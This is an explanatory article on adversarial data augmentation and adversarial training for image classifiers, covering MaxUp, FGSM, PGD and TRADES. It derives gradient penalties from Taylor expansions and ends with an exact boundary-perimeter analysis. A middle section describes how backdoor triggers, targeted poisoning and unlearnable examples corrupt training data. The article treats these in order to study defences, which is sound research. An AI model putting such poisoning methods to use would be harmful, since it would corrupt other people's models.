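# Adversarial data augmentation and the smoothness of decision boundaries

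## Training on the worst of several altered copies

Adversarial data augmentation is a method for training classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into fixed classes. Engineers have long trained image classifiers on altered copies of their data, such as photographs shifted by a few pixels, flipped or partly blacked out. The copies keep the correct label and enlarge a limited dataset. The adversarial version makes the same kind of copies but trains only on whichever one the classifier currently gets most wrong. Some researchers use it to raise accuracy on ordinary test data, and others use it to defend against people who tamper with a classifier's inputs or training data. The usual explanation of why it helps concerns the shape of the surface that separates one class from another.

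### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using only height and weight, so that each animal is a point on a plane. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the higher score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, which here is the line between the cat region and the dog region. An example's boundary distance is its distance to the nearest point on that line. Images work the same way with more axes. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a point with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates.

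Training also needs a loss, L(x, y; θ), a number that is large when a classifier with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability on the input x. For cats, the loss forms a landscape over the paper, low deep inside cat territory and rising towards the boundary and beyond it. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is the arrow at each point that gives the steepest way uphill, and its length is the slope. (Ordinary training uses a different gradient, which gives the change in the loss when the weights move and the input stays put.)

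The slope of the loss with respect to the input can change while the decision boundary stays the same. For a straight boundary with score s = w·x + b and loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a cat, the slope at a cat is ‖w‖ / (1 + eˢ). Multiplying w and b by ten changes the slopes, but the boundary does not move and every input keeps its label. If ‖w‖ was originally 1, the slope at a cat one unit inside the boundary falls from 0.27 to about 0.0005, while the slope at a cat a tenth of a unit inside rises from 0.48 to 2.7.

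### Average loss and maximum loss

Ordinary augmentation draws m altered copies x′₁, …, x′ₘ of each training example and minimises their average loss:

minimise over θ: the mean over all examples of (1/m) · [L(x′₁) + … + L(x′ₘ)]

Worst-case augmentation puts a maximum where the average stood:

minimise over θ: the mean over all examples of max[L(x′₁), …, L(x′ₘ)]

Where the loss slopes, random shifts to the input lower it about as often as they raise it, so the slope's effect cancels out of the average loss over the altered copies but not out of the maximum. This is the intuition behind a theorem that turns the maximum into a penalty on the input gradient.

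The theorem comes from Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, who gave the sampled form of worst-case augmentation its name. One update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training examples and draw m random copies of each. The alteration can be noise, a random crop, cutout (which blacks out a patch) or CutMix (which pastes in a patch from another image and mixes the labels in proportion).
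2. Run all the copies forward through the network and record their losses.
3. For each example, keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the rest.
4. Backpropagate through the surviving copy alone, which means working out how its loss depends on each weight, and move the weights a small step downhill.

Discarding the other copies does not change the gradient, because the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of its largest term. With m = 1, the procedure is ordinary augmentation.

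Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used this method before it had a name. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, they trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, and compared this with training on one random rotation and shift at a time. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift that they tested. On CIFAR-10, the standard network passed on 2.8% of images, the network with random augmentation on 58.9% and the worst-of-ten network on 69.2%. On ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million larger photographs, the three figures were 31.4%, 32.9% and 52.8%. Random augmentation also lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by ten points, while worst-of-ten training avoided this loss. Training on the worst copy therefore improves robustness more than training on a random one, at least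 for rotations and shifts.

Training on the worst copy also takes more computation. MaxUp needs m forward passes and one backward pass per example, while standard training needs one of each. Engstrom and colleagues put the slowdown for ten copies at roughly a factor of six. Gong and colleagues at first described the overhead as insignificant, but the later conference version, *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2021), described it as "non-negligible". With four copies, the time for one epoch (one pass through the data) of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet rose from 3.6 hours to 5.2. Picking the worst copy from shrunken images reduced that to 4.4 hours with no loss of accuracy.

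More copies are not always better. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a ResNet-110 network reached 73.6% accuracy with one copy, 75.3% with four and 74.4% with twenty. A larger network did best with ten. Gong and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test images, which was mainly what they wanted to improve.

### Searching with the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The adversarial budget ε is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in a stated norm. In the maximum norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples the classifier still gets right under a stated attack.

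Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst point within such a budget. In thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the input gradient, so a random step hardly climbs at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient instead. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

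Each pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the worst change that moves no pixel by more than ε, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum can grow with the number of pixels, so thousands of changes too small to see can together raise the loss a lot.

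Adversarial training is worst-case augmentation that uses this kind of search instead of random draws. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on an equal mix of the clean loss and the FGSM loss. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples, so the noise gave almost no protection. The 17.9% figure is optimistic because the test used the same attack as the training.

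Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with several smaller ones. In projected gradient descent (PGD) the search starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′))]

where α is the step size and Π clips the result back to within ε of the original image. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The network got 87.3% of clean images right and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That is decent evidence that the search gets close to the true maximum, though an isolated higher peak could escape it.

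Gradient search works poorly for some other alterations. When Engstrom and colleagues used 200 gradient steps to find harmful rotations and shifts, a standard CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy, but using the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for each image cut accuracy to 20.1%. Adversarial training against one kind of alteration can also leave a network vulnerable to another. In the same study, a CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel changes classified only 6% of images correctly under all 775 tested combinations of rotation and shift.

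According to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) in *Fast is better than free*, PGD training with N steps takes about N times as long as standard training, while training with a single FGSM step takes about twice as long. They found that single-step training could nearly match PGD if the step began from a random point within the budget. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44% with a random start and zero when the step began at the original image. But single-step training can also fail without warning. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a run in which robust accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training. A low worst-case loss in training is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attack used to find the worst case is weak. Resetting the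 weights to their own running average whenever robustness dropped prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs with a modified single-step method.

### Attacks on the training data

An adversarial example is an altered input to an unchanged classifier. Data poisoning instead alters the examples used to train the classifier, and it takes several forms.

A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen trigger. For example, the attacker might put a small patch on training images of trucks so that the network learns to treat the patch as a sign of a truck, and later add the patch to a picture of a deer. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker makes small changes to a fraction of the training images, often with their labels still correct, so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered input. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks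 Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) describes both attacks as ways to "gerrymander" the decision boundary around the target, so that the network behaves normally nearly everywhere but has a small, erratic pocket of the wrong class where the attacker wants it.

Unlearnable examples are meant to make the training data useless. Someone adds a small perturbation to every training image and keeps the labels. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as quickly overfitting to the perturbations, so that it does well on perturbed images and badly on clean ones. A backdoored network, by contrast, stays accurate on clean images, which makes the tampering harder to notice.

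The usual measure for backdoors and targeted poisoning is poison success, the share of trials or triggered inputs in which the attack produces the output the attacker wanted. Any defence looks better against an attacker who does not know about it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### Two meanings of implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, call a technique explicit regularisation if it exists "specifically and solely" to limit what the model can fit. The standard example is weight decay, which penalises large weights. The paper calls regularisation implicit if it comes from a feature of the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm that has another purpose,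 and it classes data augmentation as implicit. Earlier work had used the terms inconsistently and had classed augmentation as explicit.

Their implicit category covers two mechanisms that need to be distinguished here. One is a penalty contained in the objective itself. The MaxUp loss has no explicit gradient penalty term, but if expanding the maximum produces one, it changes which weights are best and so affects the result of any optimiser that truly minimises the loss.

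The other is the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well on the objective. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the best-known case in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly, usually infinitely many can, and scaling up the weights of any of them drives the logistic loss towards zero. Even without a penalty, gradient descent converges to the boundary whose distance to the closest training examples is largest. It converges extremely slowly and continues to do so long after the training error has reached zero. The result is now textbook material, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a canonical example of implicit regularisation.

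If augmentation helps by acting as a hidden penalty, then adding the same penalty explicitly to ordinary training should reproduce the benefit. An optimiser's bias towards certain solutions, by contrast, is present with or without augmentation and need not lead to smoothness. In the case that Soudry and colleagues analysed, the boundary is flat from the start, and gradient descent determines only where it lies.

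### The three-link explanation

Borgnia and colleagues tried MaxUp, with four random cutouts per image, as a defence against targeted poisoning. Poison success fell sharply, and they took this as support for the view that MaxUp "implicitly imposes a gradient penalty, thus smoothing decision boundaries". Spelled out, the explanation is a chain of claims:

- Minimising the worst-case loss amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient.
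- The penalty makes the decision boundary smoother.
- A smoother boundary resists adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

Borgnia and colleagues credit the view to Gong and colleagues, whose theorem covers only the claim about the penalty. The theorem assumes the alterations are small, and blacking out a patch of an image is not obviously a small alteration.

The step from the penalty to the boundary, marked by the word "thus", needs its own evidence. In the cat example, the slope at most points could fall almost to zero while the boundary stayed exactly where it was. The meaning of "smoother" is also unclear. A smoother boundary might bend less sharply, have fewer pockets, or simply lie further from the data, and a boundary can have one of these properties without the others. Mądry and colleagues, however, drew a sketch in which the robust boundary is the more complicated one.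 A straight line separates two groups of points, but it cuts through some of the squares that mark the adversary's budget around each point, and a boundary that avoids every square has to wind between them. The sketch is only an illustration, so the behavior of real networks' boundaries has to be measured.

A drop in poisoning success is weak evidence of a smoother decision boundary unless researchers also examine the boundary itself. Cutout blacks out part of each training image, which may remove some of the attacker's changes. The defence could then work even if the boundary were no smoother than before.

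## The gradient penalty derived for small changes

The claim that worst-case augmentation contains a hidden penalty rests on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its value, slope and curvature there. For small random noise, the claim is a theorem with a short proof. The same argument gives a much stronger penalty when an adversary searches a ball of possible changes. It also shows that ordinary augmentation carries a penalty, contrary to the paper that proved the theorem.

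### The worst of several noisy copies

Take one training example x and write g for its input gradient, ∇ₓL(x). Copy number i is x + zᵢ, where each coordinate of the noise zᵢ is an independent normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Gong and colleagues prove their theorem for this kind of noise, assuming that the loss has second derivatives with respect to the input. The loss on one copy expands as

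L(x + zᵢ) = L(x) + g·zᵢ + ½ zᵢᵀHzᵢ + …

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The term g·zᵢ comes from the slope and grows in proportion to σ. The term with H comes from the curvature and grows with σ², so it shrinks faster than the slope term as the noise gets smaller.

All m copies share the term L(x), so it comes out of the maximum. Dropping the curvature terms changes the maximum by no more than the largest of them, which is of order σ². Averaging over the random draws (written E) then gives

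E[maxᵢ L(x + zᵢ)] = L(x) + E[maxᵢ g·zᵢ] + O(σ²)

The rest of the proof uses one property of Gaussian noise, which is that it has the same distribution in every direction. The product g·zᵢ equals the length of g times the component of zᵢ that points along g. That component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whether the input has two coordinates or three thousand. Hence

expected worst loss = L(x) + c‖g‖ + O(σ²)

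where c is σ times the expected largest of m standard normal draws. With one copy c is zero, because a single draw goes down the slope as often as up.

| Copies m | c | c as a share of the noise's length in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.9% |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 3.2% |

Gong and colleagues bound c between 0.23σ√(log m) and √2·σ√(log m) rather than computing it. Both bounds grow very slowly with m. Going from four copies to sixteen quadruples the forward passes but strengthens the penalty by only about 72%.

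The last column of the table compares sampling with an adversary. A noise vector in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has length about σ√3,072, or 55σ. An adversary allowed a change of the same length can point all of it along the gradient, which raises the loss by about 55σ‖g‖, compared with 1.03σ‖g‖ for the worst of four random draws. More sampling does not close the gap, because by the upper bound on c, random draws would need at least 10⁶⁶⁷ copies to match the adversary, and more than a quarter of a million to move even 5σ along the gradient.

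A similar gap holds for distances to the decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that in d dimensions, where the boundary is flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as long as an adversarial change to cross it. An adversary confined to a random subspace of k dimensions needs a change about √(d/k) times as long as an unconfined one. With only 1% of the dimensions available, the change must be about ten times as long, which is still far shorter than the random noise needed when d is large.

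### An adversary who searches the whole ball

Now let the adversary choose any change δ whose norm is at most ε. To first order (keeping only terms proportional to the size of the change) the worst loss is L(x) plus the largest value of g·δ within the ball. That largest value is ε times the dual norm of g, which is how mathematicians define a dual norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the result as a lemma and work out what it means for the usual budgets:

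- An ℓ₂ budget limits the Euclidean length of δ. The best change points straight along g, and the penalty is ε‖g‖₂, the gradient's ordinary length.
- An ℓ∞ budget is a limit in the maximum norm. The best change is the FGSM step, and the penalty is ε‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

With two coordinates and g = (3, 4), for example, the ℓ₂ adversary gains 5ε and the ℓ∞ adversary gains 7ε. In 3,072 dimensions, ‖g‖₁ can range from equal to ‖g‖₂, if the whole gradient sits in one coordinate, to 55 times as large, if the gradient spreads evenly over all of them. Much of this difference arises because the two norms measure distance differently, with the corners of an ℓ∞ ball √d times as far from its centre as its faces. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore compare an ℓ∞ budget of ε with an ℓ₂ budget of ε√d. On that scale, penalising either norm gave their networks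 almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

The lemma also covers the recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses. To first order, the FGSM loss is the clean loss plus ε‖g‖₁, so training on the mix is ordinary training with a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁. With an ℓ₂ adversary instead of FGSM, the mix reduces to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

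Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks by several methods, including gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and PGD, at a range of strengths. When they plotted each network's vulnerability to attack against its average gradient norm, the networks fell close to a single curve whatever the training method. The curves for gradient penalties also matched those for the corresponding adversarial training. This is good evidence that the gradient accounts for most of the damage from perturbations of the size they tested, but that size was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

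Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, apply the expansion to two forms of adversarial training. For the standard form they get the same penalty, ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Under cross-entropy (the usual classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability p given to the correct class) it equals

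(ε / p) · ‖∇ₓp‖

with the dual norm again. The division by p makes the penalty heavier on examples to which the network gives a low probability of the correct answer.

The other form is TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, which keeps the clean loss and adds a separate term for stability. This term is β times the largest divergence, within the ball, between the network's predicted probabilities on x and on the altered copy. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so it has no slope at δ = 0, and its expansion begins with a quadratic term, ½δᵀFδ. The matrix F (the Fisher information matrix) measures how fast the whole set of predicted probabilities changes as the input moves. The resulting penalty is

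(βε²/2) · ‖F_f^½ J‖²

where J, the Jacobian, holds the derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input coordinate, and F_f weights the classes. So the TRADES penalty is of order ε² where the standard one is of order ε. It also covers changes in all the class probabilities, while the standard penalty depends only on the correct one.

### The penalty in ordinary noise

Gong and colleagues argue that ordinary augmentation lacks the gradient penalty because the slope term averages to zero whenever the noise is centred on the example. This is correct to first order, but the second-order term does not cancel. It averages to σ²/2 times the trace of H, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each input coordinate.

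In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) this term turns into a gradient penalty. Suppose the network has one output f(x), the target is t, and the loss is the squared error ½(f − t)². Then

average noisy loss ≈ ½(f − t)² + (σ²/2) · [‖∇ₓf‖² + (f − t) · tr(∇²f)]

The first part of the bracket is the squared length of the output's gradient. The second part depends on the output's curvature and can be negative, which makes it awkward to minimise. Bishop shows that this part vanishes to order σ² at the optimum. The network that minimises the noisy loss outputs the average target for each input, up to a correction of order σ². The average of f − t is therefore of order σ², so the curvature part contributes only at order σ⁴. The squared-gradient part remains, and it is the Tikhonov penalty of the title. The argument assumes plentiful data and a network flexible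 enough to reach the average target.

Bishop applies the same steps to the cross-entropy loss and gets a weighted penalty that divides the squared gradient of each output probability p by p(1 − p).

Later derivations reach the penalty under other assumptions. In *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add recorded heartbeat and eye-movement signals to brain scans. Their derivation requires that the network either is close to linear along the noise or already predicts the training example almost correctly. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that for classifiers built from ReLUs, the common activation max(0, a), the curvature of the class scores is zero almost everywhere, so the curvature part vanishes without any assumption about fit. The paper's own method uses a smooth activation to keep that part.

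There is some direct evidence that averaged noise lowers a network's sensitivity. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares world models trained with and without Gaussian noise on their inputs. These models predict how a scene will change after an action. The noise-trained model had the smaller Jacobian norm on every task. The result concerns how the network responds to its input, not the decision boundary of a classifier.

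So ordinary noise also adds a gradient penalty, but on a different gradient from MaxUp's. MaxUp's leading term involves the loss gradient, which under squared error is (f − t)∇ₓf. This gradient shrinks as the network fits the example, even if the output still changes steeply nearby. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) raises this objection to penalising the loss gradient and penalises the gradients of the outputs instead. Bishop's term has no factor of f − t, so it still applies when the network fits the example perfectly.

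MaxUp keeps this second-order effect. Choosing the worst of four copies shifts the noise by about σ along one direction and leaves it random in all the others, so most of the ordinary noise penalty remains. For squared error and four copies, MaxUp's first-order term is 1.03σ|f − t|·‖∇ₓf‖ and the ordinary noise penalty is ½σ²‖∇ₓf‖². The first-order term is smaller when the network's error on the example is below about half of σ‖∇ₓf‖, the typical change in output that the noise causes. Late in training, much of the smoothing from MaxUp with Gaussian noise could therefore come from a penalty that ordinary noise also produces.

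### Changes too large for the expansion

The linear approximation is accurate only while the gradient stays roughly constant between x and the altered copy. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) bounds the error by ½Kr² for a change of length r, assuming the loss's input gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. Doubling the budget doubles the gradient penalty but quadruples this bound. K is hard to compute for a deep network, and it can grow during training because it depends on the weights.

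That dependence weakens the link between the two training problems. For fixed weights, the worst-case loss and the penalised loss converge to each other as ε shrinks. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, point out that such results do not show that the same weights minimise both. An optimiser could reach weights where the gradient is small at x but the loss rises sharply a short distance away. The sudden collapse of single-step adversarial training that Pan recorded looks like an example. With two classes and a loss that only counts errors, an exact penalty on the boundary, called the nonlocal perimeter, replaces the approximation.

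The available experiments suggest that realistic budgets are too large for the small-change approximation. Helland and VanHoudnos trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the two approximate penalties at ε = 8/255, giving the gradient penalty 64 times its weight in the expansion. Under a 50-step attack, both networks did better than undefended ones but worse than networks trained with FGSM, PGD or TRADES. They also had the lowest accuracy on clean images.

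*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found a similar pattern on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with a regulariser built on a different first-order approximation. At small budgets the regulariser was indistinguishable from adversarial training with 40 gradient steps per update. In the ℓ∞ comparison, adversarial training was ahead at every budget listed, by 35 percentage points at a budget of 0.150. The paper attributes the decline to the approximation, which is accurate only near the training input.

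The penalty also applies only at the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. A small training penalty is therefore poor evidence of small gradients on new inputs.

### Networks with kinks

The theorem assumes that the loss has second derivatives, but the loss of a ReLU network does not have them everywhere. Each ReLU switches between a flat and a sloping piece when its input passes zero. These switches divide the input space into regions. The class scores are linear within each region, and the gradient can jump at the borders between regions.

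*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves that a version of PGD training is exactly equivalent to penalizing the largest stretch the network's Jacobian can produce in any direction. This version uses the distance between the clean and altered class scores as its loss. The equivalence holds in the limit of large steps, provided that the whole ball fits inside the region around x. Repeated gradient steps approach the direction of largest stretch, but the single gradient in the MaxUp theorem may point elsewhere. The paper gives this as a reason why gradient penalties and single-step training protect poorly against attacks with many steps.

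The gradient at x does not predict the slope beyond a border. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that the loss of a ReLU network may rise steeply very close to a point where its gradient is small. The analysis of average noise has the same problem. Zero curvature "almost everywhere" excludes the borders, where all the bending takes place, and *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022) notes that its expansion needs corrections when the noise crosses one.

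### Cutout and crops

The poisoning defence that prompted the three-link explanation used cutout, not Gaussian noise. Suppose a 16-by-16-pixel patch covers part of a CIFAR-10 image, and the covered pixels differ from the fill colour by a quarter of the brightness range in each channel. The patch changes 768 coordinates, each by about eight times the usual adversarial budget. The Euclidean length of the total change is about four times the maximum that budget allows. The theorem gives no reason to expect the remainder to be small for a change that large.

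Cutout also shifts the example on average, because it always moves a pixel towards the fill colour, whereas Gaussian noise moves it up as often as down. If the patch covers each pixel with probability q and the fill colour is a, the average change is q(a − x), and the average loss keeps a first-order term, q(a − x)·g. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derive the same kind of term for salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. They bound it by a multiple of the gradient's norm and describe it as a penalty on the Jacobian. But training can make the term negative by giving the loss a steep downward slope in the direction of the average change, so their upper bound does not show that the norm will shrink.

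Even for a faint patch, where the linear approximation might hold, worst-case cutout would restrict only part of the gradient. To first order, it penalises the largest value of g·δᵢ, where δᵢ is the change that patch i makes to this image. A patch can be centred on any of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, so with a fixed fill colour the changes span at most 1,024 of the 3,072 dimensions. Any part of the gradient in the other 2,048 or more dimensions adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is.

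The same holds for any alteration that moves the input in only some directions. Ballyk and colleagues show that centred noise with an arbitrary covariance penalises the Jacobian only along the directions in which the noise varies. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, consider data that lie on a curved surface inside a larger space. If the noise moves points only along the surface, the penalty covers only that part of the gradient. Small crops and rotations roughly do this, since they turn one natural-looking photograph into another. An attacker who changes pixels individually can leave the surface and exploit slopes that the augmentation never penalised.

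### A small gradient and an unmoved boundary

The expansion describes the loss, so even where it is accurate, a smaller loss gradient need not mean a better boundary. In the previous section's cat example, multiplying w and b by ten changed the slopes of the loss but not the boundary. The table below gives fuller figures for the cat one unit inside the boundary. Its last row uses an exact formula for the worst-case loss, which is available because an ℓ₂ adversary with budget ε can lower the score s by exactly ε‖w‖ when the boundary is flat.

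| | ‖w‖ = 1 | ‖w‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Clean loss | 0.313 | 0.000045 |
| Length of the input gradient | 0.269 | 0.00045 |
| Worst loss at ε = 1.5, first-order estimate | 0.717 | 0.0007 |
| Worst loss at ε = 1.5, exact | 0.974 | 5.007 |

The gradient falls by a factor of almost 600, yet any adversary with a budget above 1 defeats both classifiers. At ε = 1.5, the first-order estimate gives the scaled-up classifier a much lower worst-case loss than the other classifier, but its true worst-case loss is about five times as high. Because the score is linear, the error comes entirely from the logistic loss, which is almost flat deep inside the cat region and steep near and beyond the boundary.

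Using the exact worst-case loss helps only if the budget is large enough to reach the decision boundary. At ε = 0.5, neither classifier is vulnerable, yet the exact worst-case loss still falls from 0.474 to 0.007 when the weights grow. The average-noise penalty does not help either. For this classifier it is (σ²/2)·p(1 − p)·‖w‖², where p is the probability given to "cat", and it falls by a factor of about 43 with the same increase in the weights.

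The same scaling raised the gradient for the cat a tenth of a unit inside the boundary. The gradient at distance r from the boundary grows with ‖w‖ until ‖w‖·r reaches about 1.28, then shrinks. With large weights, the penalty therefore comes mainly from the few examples closest to the boundary, and one way to reduce it is to move the boundary away from them. A gradient penalty could plausibly increase the boundary distance this way, but the effect depends on where the data lie and how large the weights have become. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge the scaling problem. They found a close match between gradient norms and vulnerability in networks that all had the same architecture and were trained on the same data.

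Finlay and Oberman give a condition that scaling cannot satisfy so cheaply. They use a loss ℓ based on the difference between class scores, which equals a fixed value ℓ₀ exactly at the boundary, and write ω(ε) for the largest error of the linear approximation within distance ε. No change smaller than ε can fool the classifier if

[ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)] / ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

with the dual norm in the denominator. A small gradient helps only if the gap in the numerator stays large and the approximation error stays small. Finlay and Oberman's own example of failure is a network that divides its class scores by a large constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The gradients shrink, but all the probabilities drift towards equality, so the gap closes too and robustness does not improve. For the flat boundary between cats and dogs, with ℓ = −s, the approximation error is zero and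 the left-hand side equals s/‖w‖. That is the boundary distance itself, and multiplying the weights by ten does not change it.

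## The boundary-length penalty derived without approximation

The 0-1 loss avoids the scaling problem because it only counts errors. It is 1 if the classifier gets an example wrong and 0 otherwise, so multiplying all the weights by ten does not change it. For two classes, the worst-case version of this loss exactly equals the ordinary error rate plus a penalty on the boundary, whatever the size of the budget.

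### An exact count of the errors

Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, and suppose it labels everything else 0. The ordinary risk is the probability that it mislabels an example. The adversarial risk is the probability that it mislabels at least one point within distance ε of an example. Every example falls into one of three groups:

- The classifier gets the example wrong. It then counts towards both risks, because the adversary can simply leave it alone.
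- The classifier gets it right, and gives the same label to every point within ε. It counts towards neither risk.
- The classifier gets it right, but the other region comes within ε. It counts towards the adversarial risk only.

So the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary risk by exactly the probability of a correctly classified example within ε of the boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, divide this probability by ε and call the result a nonlocal perimeter:

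adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per_ε(A)

Per_ε(A) = (1/ε) · [ρ₀(outer strip) + ρ₁(inner strip)]

The outer strip is the set of points outside A but less than ε from it, and ρ₀ is the probability that an example lies there and has label 0. The inner strip is the set of points inside A but less than ε from its edge, and ρ₁ is the probability that an example lies there and has label 1. The formula omits examples in either strip that have the opposite label because the classifier already gets them wrong, so the ordinary risk includes them.

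The name "perimeter" comes from the geometry of thin strips. In two dimensions, a strip of width ε along a boundary of length ℓ has an area of about ℓε, and dividing by ε leaves the length, weighted by the density of the data there. As with ordinary length, the perimeters of the union and overlap of any two regions add up to no more than the perimeters of the regions themselves. Bungert and colleagues use this inequality to replace the search over regions with a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. The classifier may then output any score between 0 and 1, and thresholding an optimal score gives an optimal region.

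In other ways, the nonlocal perimeter differs from a length. Like the gradient penalty, it depends on the norm that limits the adversary, because the norm sets the thickness of the strips. It is also zero for a boundary that runs through empty space, however long or crooked the boundary is.

This last property explains the winding robust boundary in the sketch by Mądry and colleagues. Bungert and colleagues reproduce the sketch and point out that the winding boundary is longer than the straight one but has a smaller nonlocal perimeter. Penalizing the nonlocal perimeter can therefore make a boundary more crooked.

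### A pocket of the other class

Suppose a disc of radius 1 contains label-1 examples with total probability q, spread evenly. Label-0 examples surround it at a density of 0.01 per unit area, and the budget is ε = 0.2. Without an adversary, the best classifier assigns label 1 inside the disc and label 0 outside it, and makes no errors.

If the classifier keeps the disc, the adversary can cause errors on both sides of its edge. The outer strip has area π(1.2² − 1²) = 1.38, so it contains label-0 examples with probability 0.0138. The inner strip contains 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the label-1 examples. The total error is therefore 0.0138 + 0.36q. Deleting the disc, so that the classifier labels everything 0, removes the boundary but misclassifies all the label-1 examples, giving an error of q. Of these two options, deletion has the lower error when q is below 0.0138/0.64, or about 0.0216.

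The classifier does better with its boundary at radius 0.8, where no perturbation can move a label-0 example across it, or at radius 1.2, where no perturbation can move a label-1 example across it.

| Region labelled 1 | Adversarial risk | q = 0.01 | q = 0.03 | q = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1 | 0.0138 + 0.36q | 0.0174 | 0.0246 | 0.0354 |
| Nothing | q | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0600 |
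| Disc of radius 0.8 | 0.64q | 0.0064 | 0.0192 | 0.0384 |
| Disc of radius 1.2 | 0.0302 | 0.0302 | 0.0302 | 0.0302 |

Shrinking the disc is always better than deleting it here, and above q ≈ 0.047 enlarging it is better still. The best disc never has the same edge as the true one. At this budget the penalty moves the pocket's boundary towards the class where the move adds less loss, but does not remove the pocket.

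That changes when ε exceeds the disc's radius. Every label-1 example in the disc is then within reach of the edge, so the adversary can cause all of them to be misclassified even if the classifier keeps the disc. Keeping the disc, or any smaller part of it, also exposes the label-0 examples nearby, so deleting it gives a lower error for any q. Only a much larger region could do better. With ε = 1.1, a disc of radius 2.1 would protect all the label-1 examples but add an error of 0.29 from label-0 examples, so it improves on deletion only if q is larger than 0.29.

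### Thin regions and smooth solutions

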